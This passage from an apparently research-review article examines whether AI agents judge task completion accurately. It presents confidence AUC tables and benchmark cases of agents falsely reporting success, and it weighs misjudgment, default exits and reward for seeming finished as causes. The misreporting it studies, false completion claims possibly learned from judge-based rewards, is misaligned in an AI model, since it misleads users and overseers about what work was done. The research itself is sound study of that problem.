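| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 41% | 0.583 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 39% | 0.585 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 38% | 0.594 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 50% | 0.561 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 62% | 0.671 | 0.820 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these results do not establish a systematic link between early prediction and either size or success rate. Kimi K2.6, the largest and most successful model, was the best at predicting failure halfway through but the worst at recognising it at the end, although the differences between models at the end were small. It might have ranked last there because a model that gets most of the easier questions right fails mainly on those where a wrong answer is hard to spot.

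A model with a high AUC can still be overconfident, because AUC measures only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Average confidence was 77 halfway through the runs, although only 31 per cent of them succeeded, and it was still 65 at the end. On average across models and tests, more than half of the wrong answers came with a final confidence of at least 80. A model that declared itself finished at that level would make many false claims of completion, even if it ranked its answers well.

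The low scores halfway through do not necessarily show poor judgment, because agents often abandon one line of search for another, as Li and colleagues point out. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four searches that it then abandoned, and reached 95 after it combined the clues in a different way. In the main experiment, agents also rated their confidence that the current step would turn up something useful, not that the final answer would be right. Two other ways of asking for confidence, both tried on one model, gave the same overall pattern.

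Still, a newer model, GLM-5.1, gave some early warning of failure when it read partial records of GLM-4.7's runs on one of the tests and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

On programming tasks, where changes of direction are rarer, confidence halfway through was more informative. The two Qwen3.5 models also differed there, with an AUC of 0.78 for the 122-billion-parameter model and 0.66 for the 27-billion-parameter one. It is not obvious which is larger in practice, because the 122-billion-parameter model uses only 10 billion parameters per token.

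For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence is low. With two models on three tests, this was more accurate than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped, and it took a similar number of steps.

### Three explanations of a false claim

An agent might falsely claim success because it has misjudged the state of its work, because it usually ends tasks by claiming success, or because training rewarded it for seeming to have finished. Greater capability should affect these causes differently.

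| Explanation | Where false claims should be most common | Likely effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged state | Near misses and states that are hard to see | Fewer false claims |
| Default exit | Anywhere, however little the agent has done | Little change without different training |
| Reward for seeming finished | Where nobody can check the work | Possibly more, and more convincing, false claims |

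Claude Sonnet 4 misjudged completion in one VIGIL episode. It began in front of a closed microwave and had to report whether the microwave was open or closed. It wrote that it couldn't see a microwave, turned away, walked forward and reported that "the blue microwave on the counter" was closed. "Closed" was the correct answer, but the report didn't count because the microwave it had been asked about was no longer in view. Better vision would probably have prevented this error.

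Better perception could also partly explain why Astra's claims on the robot tasks were accurate. Astra worked out positions by comparing two camera views in all 75 of its attempts. Opus did so in 10 attempts in one harness and 24 in the other, and relied mainly on touch. An agent that can locate an object before picking it up can use the same method to check where the object ended up, but Lyu and colleagues don't report how often Astra used it for this check.

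Misjudgment explains completion claims less well when agents make them regardless of the work they have done. In VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 4 filed reports almost regardless of the result. GPT-5.4 came close to this, filing reports in 99 per cent of the episodes it had completed and 86 per cent of those it hadn't. Many false claims came from agents that had made no progress, which is also consistent with agents claiming completion by default when they stop, though it doesn't prove that they do.

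Such a habit doesn't necessarily weaken as models become more capable, but it can change with training or the setting. Claude Sonnet 4 ended nearly every VIGIL episode itself, while Claude Sonnet 5 ended only 6 of its 75 robot attempts. The two tests have different tasks and limits, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, neither habit is a sign of good judgment, and the newer model's failure is the opposite of the older one's.

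The idea that models learn to seem finished has the least direct evidence, but it could happen if a developer rewards an agent based on ratings from a judge, a language model that reads the record of each run. Some of the judges tested in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gave better ratings to runs that ended confidently, so training an agent on their ratings would reward confident endings whether or not the work was done. A more capable agent might learn to end confidently faster and write more persuasive reports.

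The same study found a false claim in only 3 per cent of failures when the simulated customer could check the result. This fits the reward explanation and misjudgment equally well, because a customer who says the phone still doesn't work would also correct an honest mistake. Across the models in the study, the share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13 to 79 per cent, which suggests that training matters a good deal but doesn't show which part of it matters.

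Researchers could help separate the last two explanations by adding an action that ends the run without any claim about the result. An agent that claims success just to end the task should often use this action, while one that has learned to seem finished should keep claiming success. To test the effect of rewards directly, researchers could train two copies of one model, rewarding one through a verifier that checks the real result and the other through a judge that reads the closing message. If the second copy made more false claims on the same failures, the difference in rewards would be responsible.

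### The best case for improvement and the best case against

The strongest evidence for improvement comes from GPT-6 Astra, the most successful system on the robot tasks. It reported success on nearly all the tasks it had finished and reported 14 of its 20 failures. Its lead over Opus holds even under the worst assumption about silent attempts, and the two systems failed at similar stages. On VIGIL, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first in both task completion and $d'$. There is good reason to expect this pattern, because checking a result draws on many of the same skills as producing it. Even if a model's judgment is no better, users can trust its claims of success more when it fails less often.

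The best evidence that more capable models don't judge completion better comes from comparisons that hold more factors constant. Qwen3.6-27B completed more tasks than its predecessor but was no better at distinguishing finished from unfinished work. Turning on thinking changed one model's judgment far more than the move to a new Qwen generation did, yet made the model less successful at the tasks. Confidence at the end of a research task was about as informative in a model with 27 billion parameters as in one with a trillion. By contrast, Astra and Opus come from different companies and differ in training, harness and much else, so Astra's advantage may come from something other than its greater skill, such as training that rewarded honest reports of failure.

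The case against also has a weakness, since nearly all its evidence comes from open models less capable than Astra or Opus 5. Judgment might improve only once a model perceives its surroundings well enough to check its work, and most of the models in VIGIL may not have reached that point. Researchers could test this by showing successive models from one developer the same set of end states, some finished and some with a small flaw, and asking each model whether the task is done. Every model would judge the same end states, so differences in their answers could not come from the models having failed in different ways.
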